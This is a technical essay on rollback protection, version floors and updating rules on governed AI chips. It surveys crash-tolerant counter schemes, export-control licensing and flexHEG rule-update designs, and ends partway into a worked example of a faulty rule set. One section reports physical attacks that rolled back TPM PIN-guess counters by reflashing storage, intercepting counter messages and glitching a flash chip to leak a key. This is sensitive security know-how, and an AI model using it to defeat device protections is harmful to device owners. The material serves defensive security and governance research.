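A counter protects stored data only if the device links the data to the counter's value. Suppose a chip records how many hours of computing a customer has used out of an allowance of 1,000. It keeps the record on an ordinary disk, protected against alteration and labelled with the counter's value. By Friday the customer has used 900 hours, and the owner puts back Monday's record, which shows 200. That record is labelled 500, but the counter is now at 507, so the chip rejects it.

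The same check can lock out an owner who has done nothing wrong:

1. The counter is at 507, and the record on the disk has the label 507.
2. A job finishes, and the chip raises the counter to 508.
3. The power fails before the chip can save the new record.
4. When the power returns, the counter is at 508, but the newest record in existence is labelled 507.
5. The chip rejects that record as out of date. Nobody can produce one labelled 508, so the chip never accepts a record again.

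From inside the chip, this looks the same as an owner restoring an old copy. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that the protected program may therefore report an attack when the server is honest.

Saving the record before raising the counter doesn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves a record labelled 508 and a counter at 507. CRISP works in this order, and Hartono and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't start again after such a crash without a fresh environment. The chip could accept a record that is one step ahead, but it would then have to withhold the job's results until the counter had risen. Otherwise the owner could take the results, cut the power and restore record 507, and the job would not be counted.

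A program can leak information even while it withholds its results. Parno and colleagues considered a two-stage scheme in which the program first prepares an encrypted result and reveals it once the change is final. They rejected it partly because an attacker could time a password check, infer that the guess was wrong, and abandon the request before the guess was counted.

The crash problem mostly doesn't affect rule sets, because the signers number them and other copies exist. A chip can save rule set 43 and then raise its floor from 42 to 43. If the power fails in between, the chip has version 43 and a floor of 42, which satisfies the acceptance rule. If it raised the floor first, it would refuse 42 after the crash, but the owner could download 43 again. The lockout is permanent only for data that the device produces, such as usage records or counts of wrong passwords.

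### Recovering without going back

Parno and colleagues want a protected program to have two properties, which they call state continuity. An attacker can't make it continue from an old state, and a crash can't leave it permanently stuck. Their solution replaces the counter with a short summary of everything the program has been asked to do:

new summary = Hash(old summary, latest request).

Before each request, ordinary software saves the current record and the request to disk. The protected program stores the new summary in protected memory, and only then carries out the request. Suppose the request is to charge a customer 50 hours and the power fails before the new record reaches the disk. After the restart, the software supplies the old record and the request again. The program hashes them together, and the result matches the stored summary, which confirms that this is the request it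 had already accepted. It then repeats the work and produces the missing record. If the owner changes the charge to 5 hours, the hash doesn't match and the program rejects the request.

Repeating a request is safe only if it gives the same result each time. The program must therefore be deterministic, with random numbers generated from a saved seed and the time supplied as part of the request. An honest machine can then recover as long as its disk still holds the last record and request. A machine-checked proof shows that nobody can return the program to an old state.

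For every request, the basic version of *Memoir* writes to permanent memory, which is slow and wears out with use. In a faster version, the program keeps part of the summary in a TPM register that empties at shutdown, and copies it to permanent memory just before then. This reduces the permanent writes to two per start, which the designers estimated would let the memory last over 136 years. But this version needs a backup power supply to warn of a power cut. If the power fails without warning, the program detects that part of the summary is missing and stops, so the lockout returns.

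*ICE* (Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens, 2014) also avoids a secure permanent write for every change, but its scheme is passive, meaning cutting the power can't break its protection. It aims to let a program that isn't under attack resume after a crash or power loss, whenever it happens. However, Brandenburger and colleagues observe that earlier crash-tolerant designs either need modified hardware or work only for deterministic operations.

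*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) states the recovery guarantee most precisely: an attacker can't pass off an old state as current, a program that has accepted an input either continues with that input or never advances, and an unexpected loss of power never leaves the system unable to resume. Ariadne does this by changing a single bit of non-volatile memory per update, which is the theoretical minimum. Burning a fuse also changes one bit, but Ariadne can change its bits back and use them again. For example, two bits can count through four values in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, with only one bit changing at each step.

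These schemes can resume only from data that still exist. If the disk fails or an attacker wipes it, the program can detect that the latest record is missing but can't recreate it.

### Keeping the memory on other machines

A counter in one machine also makes it hard to move a program to another, as cloud companies routinely do. Brandenburger and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of such counters. In their alternative, each customer of a service stores a small, fixed amount of data about the last state they saw. If the server goes back to an older state, its answers no longer match some customer's record. A data store protected this way ran at 72 to 98 per cent of its speed with SGX alone. The method can detect a rollback but not prevent one, and the customers have to trust one another.

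*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) goes further and restores the missing data. It defines a rollback attack as one that makes a program's disk reads reflect only the earlier part of what the program did. This is broader than a downgrade attack, because the old content can be the program's own data as well as an old signed release. The paper also distinguishes two levels of protection. A system with rollback detection never runs on old data but may be unable to continue, so the attack becomes a denial of service. A system with rollback resistance always recovers to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash.

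Rollbaccine runs in protected virtual machines, such as those AMD's SEV-SNP provides. It works below the file system, so programs need no changes. It encrypts each block before writing it to disk, keeps a hash of the block in protected memory and sends a copy to at least one backup machine. If a program requires a write to survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits for the backup to confirm receipt before it reports success. It copies other writes in the background, because an ordinary disk might lose those in a crash anyway.

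A restart clears the hashes from memory, so the machine gets them from the most up-to-date backup, checks its whole disk against them and replaces any block that doesn't match. It treats an ordinary crash and an attack the same way, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

With one backup, Rollbaccine slowed most tests by no more than 19 per cent, including tests of a large database and a distributed file system. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly requires confirmed writes. Its throughput fell by 71 per cent, and each operation took 2.7 times as long. Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast on writes as Nimble, an earlier system that requires changes to each program, when Nimble protected every write individually. Recovery is slower. In one test, it took nearly 18 minutes, with 655 seconds for the main machine to restart, 11 seconds to fetch the hashes and about 395 seconds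 to check a 600 GB disk.

If every machine goes down at once, Rollbaccine detects the loss but can't recover. Chu and colleagues argue that a cloud company has little reason to attack all the machines, because its customers would notice and could take action. The owner of governed AI chips might control every machine that holds a copy. Such an owner could stop the whole system but couldn't roll it back, and stopping is safer than a rollback for whoever wrote the rules. An honest owner whose data centre lost power would also be unable to recover the system, unless one of the copies was at another site.

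### Nine computers tested in 2026

Replay-protected flash seems like a good compromise in theory, with billions of steps and very little delay. To see how well it works in practice, Werling and colleagues tested flash chips from three manufacturers and nine AMD and Intel computers made between 2015 and 2025. They published their results in November 2026.

The target was the limit on PIN guesses. Windows accepts PINs as short as four digits because the TPM restricts wrong guesses. According to Microsoft, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes. In most recent PCs, the TPM is a program inside the processor with no permanent memory of its own, so it encrypts its data, including the count of wrong guesses, and saves it on a flash chip. An attacker can't read the data but may be able to restore an old copy with a lower count, which would allow more guesses.

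Every attack needed physical access to the computer. The simplest one rewrote the flash chip with an old copy of its contents. In a stronger attack, the researchers removed the chip and put their own small circuit board between it and the computer, so they could alter the messages about the counter.

| Computers | Restoring an old copy | Altering the counter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Three Intel, without a flash counter | Detected | Not tried |
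| Two Intel, with a flash counter | Detected | Worked on the one attacked, a Framework Laptop 13 |
| Two AMD, with a flash counter | Detected | Worked on the one attacked, an HP OmniBook 3 |
| Two AMD desktops, without a flash counter | Worked | Not needed |

On the HP laptop, the weakness was in AMD's use of the counter. The processor sends the flash chip a command to increment the counter but doesn't read the signed value afterwards. The inserted board blocked the command and reported success, and the processor accepted that report. The attack should work with any make of flash chip.

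On the Framework laptop, Intel's processor did read the value back, but briefly disturbing the Winbond flash chip's power supply could make the chip leak the temporary key. With that key, the researchers could sign any counter value. They had to extract it only once because Intel's processor derives the same temporary key at every start.

These attacks reduced the longest time needed to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN that protects an encrypted disk, the time fell from 19 years to 20 days.

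The manufacturers have promised little. Winbond said its engineers were evaluating the problem and that it might release a new version of the chip, but gave no date. AMD acknowledged the report without committing to a fix. Intel and the researchers consider the repeated key a weakness rather than a vulnerability, because it helps only an attacker who has already extracted a key. Microsoft rated the Windows attack as moderate and promised to raise its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits, which would lengthen the attack from 40 hours to 168 days.

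The results show the risk of putting a floor in a separate part when the likely attacker is the owner. A data centre's owner can open its servers at leisure, without having to avoid notice as a laptop thief would. None of the nine computers was an AI server, though, so the results don't show that any AI chip has these flaws. The three older-style Intel computers did better against the simple attack, apparently because the processor keeps its own counter. Werling and colleagues recommend that Intel go back to that method on machines with vulnerable flash.

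AMD could probably repair its flaw with a firmware update that reads the counter back after every increment. The researchers warn that the update would also need fuses or something similar to prevent a downgrade attack. A governed AI chip could likewise back its counter with fuses, raising the counter at every rule change and burning a fuse every four weeks. Someone who defeated the counter could then roll the rules back by four weeks at most, provided the fuse check held.

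### When the counter chip fails

A separate counter chip can also brick a device that nobody has attacked. During research by Werling and colleagues, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the flash chip in the Framework laptop. A technician could normally solder on a new one, but the processor would work only with the old chip's root key, which the researchers didn't know. Framework, which is known for repairable laptops, told them that its repair process for this board allowed only a full replacement. They could not tell whether its repair centres lacked the soldering equipment or the firmware lacked a way to pair a new chip.

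A procedure for pairing a new flash chip would make repairs easier. But a new chip's counter starts at zero, so an owner who could use the procedure freely could lower the floor by swapping the chip. To prevent this, the procedure would have to set the new counter to at least the old value. A broken chip cannot supply that value, so the manufacturer or another outside party would need a record of it.

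## Rule updates in proposals for governed AI chips

A governed AI chip needs a version floor even if its rules never change. The firmware that enforces the rules arrives as an update, and an owner who can reinstall the earlier firmware can run the chip without them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, addressed this problem for a simple rule that a chip works only while its owner has a licence. The flexHEG proposals of 2025 add rules that change over time, so a rule change can also be faulty.

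### Firmware that the owner mustn't remove

Petrie's design, called offline licensing, is meant to support American export controls. A regulator issues each licence as a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip counts down the allowance as it works and stops at zero until it receives a licence with a higher serial number than any it has used.

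Chips already in use could get this scheme through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. But their older firmware, which needs no licence, still has a valid signature. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the floor when they first install the licensing firmware, and factories to raise it on new chips. The regulator should then use attestation to check that the floor has risen. Checking only the running version would not be enough, because a chip with a low floor could pass the check and then return to the old firmware. If a chip's attestation report doesn't include the floor, Petrie hopes that the manufacturer can add it. AMD's server processors already report a committed version.

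Blocking rollback rules out a trial period for updates, because a chip that can still return to its earlier firmware can also return to unrestricted use. If the new licensing firmware crashes under load, the owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release a newer version.

An owner can also gain by not updating. The chip accepts any signed release above its floor, so Petrie warns that owners of chips last updated before a vulnerable release could exploit it indefinitely. Suppose the floor is 20, release 23 has a hole that lets the owner skip the countdown, and release 24 closes it. An owner still on release 20 can ignore 24 and install 23. Petrie recommends testing releases thoroughly and, if one still has a hole, telling owners to install the repaired version and raise the floor, but this owner has no reason to comply. The regulator could withhold licences until the chip reports a floor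 of 24, but once the owner has installed 23, the chip no longer needs licences.

The record of used licences also needs protection, because an owner who restores an old copy could reuse a licence. Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a working life of five years. A chip without suitable memory could instead request fresh authorisation every time it starts, much as an iPhone does at every installation.

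Petrie also quotes NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which lists rollback protection among the functions of a device that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts. At least one H100 model therefore has some kind of version floor, but the quoted passage doesn't specify how many steps the floor has or what event raises it.

### Counting signatures

FlexHEG would put each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that checks workloads against the rule set. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled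 Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the use of the chips in agreements between states.

In the engineering part, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if k of n listed parties have signed it, for example five of seven. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this check:

1. Compute a hash of the new firmware.
2. Go through the attached signatures, skipping any from an unlisted party and any from a party already counted.
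3. Check each remaining signature against that party's public key.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as k signatures have passed, and reject it if the list runs out first.

The pseudocode doesn't compare version numbers, so a chip running rule set 42 would accept rule set 35 again if five of the seven parties had once signed it. This is probably a simplification, because Petrie and Aarne list "secure boot with rollback protection" among the features they want in the guarantee processor. But they don't specify how this protection would apply to rule updates. Rules might have their own minimum version or share the firmware's, and the minimum might rise before the new rules have run or only after a trial. Whether an owner could undo a faulty rule set depends on these choices.

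Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter within a set range. This would help with some mistakes. If the range for a computing limit were 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, the chip would reject a mistyped 10²² as a parameter change. It would accept 10²⁴ typed instead of 10²⁵, but the smaller majority could correct that quickly.

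An update can also change who approves later updates, and a mistake there could be much harder to repair. Suppose updates need signatures from five of seven members, and the parties want to add an eighth member and require six signatures. If the new list accidentally contains only five names, the chip will still accept the update once five of the original seven have signed it. It will then require six signatures from a list of five, so no later update can pass, not even one that restores the old list. A chip could prevent this by also requiring enough signatures from the new list before adopting it. Here the five listed members could not provide six signatures, so the chip would keep the old list.

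For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie prefer requiring all members of a small group of approvers to sign each update. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and a group of smaller states could act together as one approver. In a voting system, a majority could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, so major states would probably demand enough votes to block a rule alone. Blocking a rule takes n − k + 1 votes, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass the rule, rather than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. For example, if a rule needs five of seven votes, a state with two votes cannot block it because the others still have five.

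### Making owners update

Voluntary updates are enough if a chip only attests to what it has done, because its report identifies the rules it was using. They don't work if the chip is supposed to enforce new rules, since its owner can decline to install them. Petrie and colleagues point out in the overview that the owner also controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. The chip therefore has to stop by itself unless it regularly receives something.

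In one version, the chip needs a licence that names a minimum version. The guarantee processor blocks the chip if it has run too long without a licence, or if the minimum in the licence is higher than the version it is running. The licence thus works as a floor set from outside, like the list on Apple's server, and whoever issues licences could lower it again. Whether that helps the owner of a chip running rule set 42 depends on the chip's own floor:

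| Floor in the chip | Minimum in the licence | Can the owner go back to 41? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 41 | No, because the chip refuses to install 41 |
| 41 | 42 | The chip can install 41 but won't work with it |
| 41 | 41 | Yes |

Designers who want reversible updates could therefore keep the chip's own minimum version low and rely on licences to rule out old versions. However, an owner whose licence names version 41 can return to it until the licence expires. A licence that names only a minimum version also can't exclude a faulty version 42 while allowing version 41.

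Licences can reach isolated chips because an operator can deliver them by any channel. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out, to make frequent renewals less burdensome. They would measure a licence's duration with a secure clock or a count of clock cycles. With a cycle count, the licence does not run down while the chip is idle, so an owner could store some chips while rule set 41 was in force and use them under 41 long after 42 had replaced it everywhere else. Petrie and Aarne propose usage reports as a possible safeguard.

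In the other version, the rule set itself expires. Each update would specify its own lifetime, and Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example. The first versions might last only one month, so that owners would soon have to install fixes for any bugs. If no new update arrived in time, the chip would lock or fall back to a more restrictive set of rules. The lifetime would have to end on a fixed date. If it ran from installation, a chip that spent three months in a warehouse could still run old rules for a full three months after it arrived.

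### Attesting to the new rules and returning to the old

Aarne and Petrie also considered relying on attestation instead of forced updates. Each state would prove which rule set its chips were running, and the others would threaten to retaliate against any state that fell behind on updates. They found that this can go wrong whether or not the chips allow rollback.

If the chips allow rollback, a state can install rule set 42, attest to it, then secretly return to rule set 41 and do what 42 forbids. Preventing rollback stops this, but a state can still delay installing 42 until every other state has installed it. That state alone can then do what 42 forbids, because the others can't return to 41. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that flexHEG chips will prevent rollback.

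If a chip attested to its floor (the lowest version it will accept) as well as its running version, as in the offline licensing design, other states would know whether it could secretly return to an earlier version. A chip running version 42 with a floor of 41, for example, could still go back to version 41, and other states could decide how long to tolerate that.

The chip could also attest to its history. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues describe a claim that all use of a set of devices up to some date has complied with a particular rule set. With such claims, an owner could return to version 41 to escape a fault, but could not hide having done so or claim that everything run in the meantime had complied with version 42. This would detect a violation rather than prevent it. The record would have to survive the change of version and would need its own protection against rollback.

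Delay is a harder problem because careful owners also delay. A sensible data-centre operator would install 42 on a few chips and watch them for some weeks while keeping the rest on 41. A state that wanted to exploit the looser rules for as long as possible would also keep most of its chips on 41, so the chips' reports would look the same in both cases.

An expiry date limits how long operators can delay an update, whether to check it for faults or to keep using the old rules. If rule set 41 expires on 30 June and the approvers publish 42 on 1 June, operators can wait about a month before installing it. Publishing 42 earlier would give honest operators more time to find faults but also let dishonest ones use the old rules for longer. Publishing it on 30 June would remove the advantage of delay, but every chip would have to change rule sets that day, so a fault would affect all of them at once.

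### Extending the life of the old rules

If the approvers can't agree on a new rule set before the current one expires, every chip could lock. An approver could demand concessions by threatening not to sign. The threat would be worse if that approver had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that some fraction of the approvers, possibly just one, should be able to extend the current rules past their expiry date.

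An extension might also help owners avoid a faulty update, if they haven't installed it. Suppose rule set 42 blocks legitimate work. The approvers could extend rule set 41, and chips still running it would keep working, but chips with a floor of 42 could not use the extension. This would favour operators who delayed updating, even though the designers worry about such delays.

Extensions also create a way to cheat. Suppose three approvers sign a stricter rule set, 42, but one of them secretly signs an extension of 41 and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there accept the extension as valid and cannot detect that 42 exists.

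Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, which states could combine. One is to require more signatures for an extension. With three approvers, this has the following effect:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two right-hand numbers always add up to four, or to n + 1 with n approvers, so any change that makes secret extensions harder makes blocking easier. A requirement in the middle gives no single approver either power, but Aarne and Petrie note that two of three approvers could still hold the system hostage and make demands of the third.

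Another remedy is attestation with rollback protection, in which each state proves that its chips have installed 42 and can't return to 41. This covers only the chips a state presents. A state could claim that a shipment had been lost in transit while running the chips in a secret data centre. If chips also needed operating licences, regulators could refuse to license the missing ones, but other states would want proof that nobody had issued such a licence, which is difficult to provide. Petrie and Aarne observe that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that a party has not signed something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds that party's private key.

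The remaining remedy addresses this directly by keeping each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor adds a serial number or time stamp to everything it signs, keeps a record of what it has signed, and does not sign anything that conflicts with that record. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

After signing 42, a strict version of this processor would not extend 41, even in an emergency where 42 proved faulty and every approver wanted the extension. The approvers would have to reissue the old rules as 43. Allowing an exception for faulty updates would require some way to distinguish real emergencies from false claims.

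Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, because if advanced AI could endanger everyone, it might be reasonable to let development continue only while all the major states consent. They think this would be more practical if the veto applied only to chips for research and development, while chips that run finished models for critical systems followed a permanent set of basic rules.

### A fallback that nobody can revoke

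A chip could fall back to those basic rules, the baseline rule set, when its current rules expire, so that no authority could switch it off entirely. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, had already proposed letting chips "irrevocably accept a roll-back" to some minimal rules.

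The overview describes two kinds of work that a baseline could allow. One is any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, provided the group's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger group. The other is specific work that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. If a later rule set wrongly blocked that model, an owner could fall back to the baseline and keep running the model.

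How soon an owner could return a chip to its baseline rules depends on the version of the proposal. In the interim report, all chips could revert to a permanently approved version, apparently whenever the owner chose. Aarne and Petrie write that a chip can revert to the baseline after its current rules expire. If rules lasted three months, an owner who installed a faulty set on its first day might then have to wait three months to revert.

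A baseline is useful because nobody can take it away, but that also makes it hard to repair reliably. Suppose the check on group size counts only direct connections, so that an owner can chain a thousand small groups together without breaking the limit. The approvers could publish a corrected baseline, but owners who benefit from the mistake would have no reason to install it. Petrie and Aarne call this dependence on users' cooperation a major downside of any such fallback. In effect, the baseline is an old version that the chip always accepts, even though it is below every version floor, so an attacker who finds a hole in it doesn't need a downgrade attack to exploit it.

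Designers could try to separate the permanent rules from the code that applies them, and allow forced repairs only to the code. Those repairs could fix some security holes. But whoever could change the code could also change what the rules meant in practice, for example by changing how the code counts groups, which would weaken the owner's guarantee.

The level of the baseline is also difficult to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline limits what later rules can achieve, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. However, a mistake in a restrictive baseline exposes less. They expect the whole idea to be very hard to implement in early chips and suggest that designers might add it later.

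### Rules that can only become looser

Aarne and Petrie discuss another limit on rule-makers, a "ratchet" under which each new rule set may permit more than the last but never less. (In the offline licensing paper, "ratchet" means the version floor.) The simplest way to impose this limit is to make updates optional. Owners would then install a new rule set only if it benefited them, and nobody could impose an abusive rule on them later.

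In every other design for governed chips, the owner may want an older rule set because it is looser. Under a ratchet, older rule sets are stricter, so the owner gains no freedom by going back. The chip could therefore let its owner return to old rules at any time, and an owner whose new rule set didn't work could undo it without asking anyone. The firmware would still need a floor, because old code may have security flaws that let an owner bypass the rules altogether.

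Mistakes in the other direction would be permanent. If the approvers accidentally permitted a dangerous kind of training, they could not withdraw the permission from owners who had installed it. Nor could they force owners to fix a flaw in the original firmware, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They also point out that rule-makers will often want to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger accumulates, but a ratchet would prevent this tightening.

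One proposal describes how updatable rules might work after a major incident that convinced governments of the danger of AI but left its extent unclear. The first rule set would ban all work that used more than a moderate amount of computing, and later ones would add exceptions for work known to be safe. Owners would have a reason to update, because chips with newer firmware could refuse to share advanced models with chips that couldn't prove they had it too. Over time, though, better algorithms might make even work below the original limit dangerous.

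### An update every ten minutes

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, proposed making rules updatable perhaps every ten minutes so that governments could use the chips to respond to an AI catastrophe. The guarantee processor would receive signed rule sets by broadcast, and a data diode would keep any information from leaving.

With a three-month lifetime, an owner could ignore an emergency rule for up to 90 days, which is 12,960 times as long as ten minutes. Fuses could not keep up with such frequent changes, so the minimum accepted version would have to be stored in a rewritable counter or stated in each message.

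A fast update channel could also deliver a mistyped limit to every connected chip within ten minutes, before anyone had seen a chip refuse a job because of it. A correction could travel just as fast, but only after someone had noticed the fault, traced it to the rule and collected the signatures. If five governments each took a day to review the correction, the ten-minute channel would save very little time. The approvers could let a small group act immediately in an emergency, but this would also give that group the means to cause an emergency with a bad update.

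Dalrymple argues that software without exploitable bugs is possible, citing HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. HACMS used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Formal verification could make the updater and the rule-checking code much more dependable, but it would not catch a mistyped limit. The mistake would be in the specification itself, so code that enforced the wrong number would pass verification.

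Dalrymple also wants some updates to restrict all later ones irreversibly, so that governments can make credible promises about what they will never forbid. A mistake in such an update could be as permanent as a blown fuse. Suppose the approvers mean to promise that no future rule will block jobs below 10²² operations, but they type 10²⁵. The chip will then reject any correction that blocks a job of 10²⁴ operations, even if they sign it. Reissuing the previous rules doesn't help, because the restriction applies to every later update.

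This danger may not arise soon, because Petrie and colleagues judge in the overview that chips probably can't enforce limits on future rules, at least in early versions. To enforce them, the chips would need a precise formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, which the designers would have to get right the first time.

### Who can repair a faulty update

The designers recognised the problem of bad updates early. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues called for work on how to "recover from a bad firmware update without compromising security", and listed a faulty update as a possible failure among its research questions. The 2025 engineering report has no procedure for undoing a faulty update. Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining development into four projects, on the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the logging of computations and the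 automatic checking of rules. The update process doesn't have its own project.

The basic configuration in Aarne and Petrie combines unanimous approval, expiry and extension, which together make a faulty rule harder to remove than to keep. Suppose rule set 42 accidentally slows a type of chip used mainly in one state. That state needs every approver to sign a corrected rule set 43, including a rival that benefits from the mistake. The rival can refuse or ask for something in return. The other approvers may be able to extend 42, which prolongs the fault. If they let it expire, the chips lock or fall back to the baseline.

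Aarne and Petrie analyse a more dangerous version of this problem. A state might find a hole that frees a very large number of its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change to them, leaving everyone else bound. They think even the possibility of this could make an agreement based on enforced rules unacceptable to important states, and they suspect that agreements based on verification alone would be more stable.

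An owner whose chip wrongly refuses a job also has to persuade the approvers that the fault is real, but may not want to reveal the job because it could contain trade secrets. For checks that guess the nature of a workload from patterns in its behaviour, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could build a small, harmless example that triggers the same wrong answer. This would work for many simple faults, but it would be difficult if the refusal depended on the size of the job or on something the developer couldn't identify.

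Adding more hardware wouldn't necessarily protect against a faulty rule. One option in Petrie and Aarne is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and let two outvote the third. This protects against a defect or backdoor in one of them, but if all three receive the same faulty rule, they will produce the same wrong result.

The overview describes binding commitments, which limit mistakes better, although their purpose is different. An owner voluntarily accepts a rule set for a fixed period and can't remove it early. A faulty rule expires on a known date without anyone's signature. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that rival parties could take turns committing part of their chips, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once. This would leave some chips free of a new rule while its faults emerged.

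For rules imposed from outside, the approvers could use a vote like the extension vote to reverse an update. All of them would have to sign a new rule set, but for a few weeks after its release, a majority could authorise a return to the previous one. During that time, the chip would keep its version floor at the previous version, as an AMD server does before its operator commits an update. One hostile approver could then no longer block a repair. But a majority could also use the vote to undo a strict new rule it regretted, even if the rule was not faulty.

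## One faulty rule traced through each design

The designs are easiest to compare on the same mistake. This case and all its figures are invented. A company runs 100,000 accelerators (AI chips) under rule set 41, which requires a permit for any job above 10²⁵ operations. The approvers then publish rule set 42 with a mistyped operation limit. They meant to keep the limit at 10²⁵ and also require a permit for any job that links more than 20,000 accelerators, however few operations it uses.

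### Two typing errors with opposite effects

If the limit is mistakenly set to 10²², the chips block legitimate work (the blocking fault). If it is set to 10²⁸, they run very large jobs that rule set 41 would have stopped (the permissive fault).

| Job without a permit | Rule set 41 | 42 as intended | 42 with the blocking fault | 42 with the permissive fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations on 1,000 accelerators | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
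| 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 accelerators | Refused | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| 10²⁴ operations on 30,000 accelerators | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If we consider only the limit on operations, undoing the blocking fault means returning to a looser limit, which somebody evading the rules would also want. A floor at 42 therefore prevents evasion as well as the repair. Undoing the permissive fault means returning to a stricter limit, which wouldn't help anyone evade the rules. The floor still rejects rule set 41 because it compares only version numbers.

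Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a permissive fault in December 2021. For 8 hours and 35 minutes, the policy for its automated support systems mistakenly included permission to read stored files (AWS, 2021). AWS reverted the change and said that the support systems could not have used the permission anyway. With a version floor, AWS would first have had to sign the old policy again as a new version.

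On governed chips, someone would also have to force owners to return to the earlier policy if they benefit from a faulty rule that allows too much. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie suggests that licensing could let regulators revoke access to chips in an emergency. But a chip with a valid licence would presumably keep working until the licence expired.

### Allowing a return only to stricter rules

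A chip could make an exception to its floor for older rule sets that are stricter. If J(n) is the set of jobs that rule set n allows, the chip would accept rule set m when

m ≥ floor, or J(m) is contained in J(current).

The exception gives an owner no new freedom, because the current rule set already allows every job that the older one does.

To compare two policies, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a request that the first allows and the second refuses, and then for one that the second allows and the first refuses. If only one search succeeds, the policy that allows the request is strictly more permissive. If both succeed, the policies are incomparable. Software can already make this comparison for some policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates a tool on a photo-sharing service whose developers split one policy into several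 shorter ones. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because it accidentally stops people from viewing their own private photos.

The same tool might not have exposed the blocking fault in rule set 42. It would report that 42 is less permissive than 41, which the approvers would expect because the new condition makes 42 stricter even without the fault. It would report the version with the permissive fault as incomparable with 41, which should alert them.

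That result also keeps the exception on the chip from working. Rule set 41 blocks the job of 10²⁶ operations that the faulty rule set 42 allows, but it allows the job on 30,000 accelerators that 42 blocks. The chip would have to reject 41, and rightly, because an owner could otherwise reinstall it and link 30,000 accelerators without a permit.

Incomparable rules are common in practice. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for software that acts on a user's behalf. Of 8,952 pairs of Google permissions, 5,879 covered exactly the same operations and 2,077 were incomparable, meaning that each permission covered operations the other did not. Incomparable pairs made up about two-thirds of the pairs that differed. For example, two permissions let a program read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's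 data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, while the other is Google's read-only option but covers 565. Which is stricter depends on whether one worries more about changes to data or about how much a program can read.

Giving each rule set a strictness number would hide this problem without solving it. Microsoft assigns its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, and in the two main modes Xu studied, 67 to 74 per cent of incomparable pairs had equal levels. Xu also tried four measures of risk, and for 28.7 per cent of the incomparable Google pairs, at least two of the measures differed on which option was riskier.

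Successive versions of one rule set probably have more in common than two permissions from a catalogue. A version that changes only one limit is always comparable with the previous version. But Lee and Zdancewic warn that even small changes to a policy's language or vocabulary may make two similar policies incomparable. Switching from counting operations to counting chip-hours could make two versions incomparable in this way.

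If the rules are general-purpose programs, a chip may be unable to compare them. Under Rice's theorem, no method can always determine what a program will do. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible limit on checking workloads in advance, and it also applies to comparing rule programs. A restricted rule language, like the one AWS's tool analyses, avoids this problem.

A chip could also avoid ranking rule sets by applying two at once and running a job only if both allow it. The combination can never be looser than either rule set alone. For the permissive fault, 41 sets the limit of 10²⁵ and the faulty 42 adds the condition on linked accelerators, so together they enforce what the approvers intended. Combining rule sets can't fix the blocking fault, because adding a rule set never allows a job that another one refuses. The chip would have to restrict who may add old rules, or an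 intruder could stop the whole fleet by adding a very strict set.

### The blocking fault in six designs

Only the blocking fault leaves accelerators idle, so its cost is easier to count. Suppose that:

- the fault blocks a tenth of the company's work, leaving 10,000 accelerators idle;
- the company traces the refusals to rule set 42 after three days;
- moving the fleet to another rule set takes two hours;
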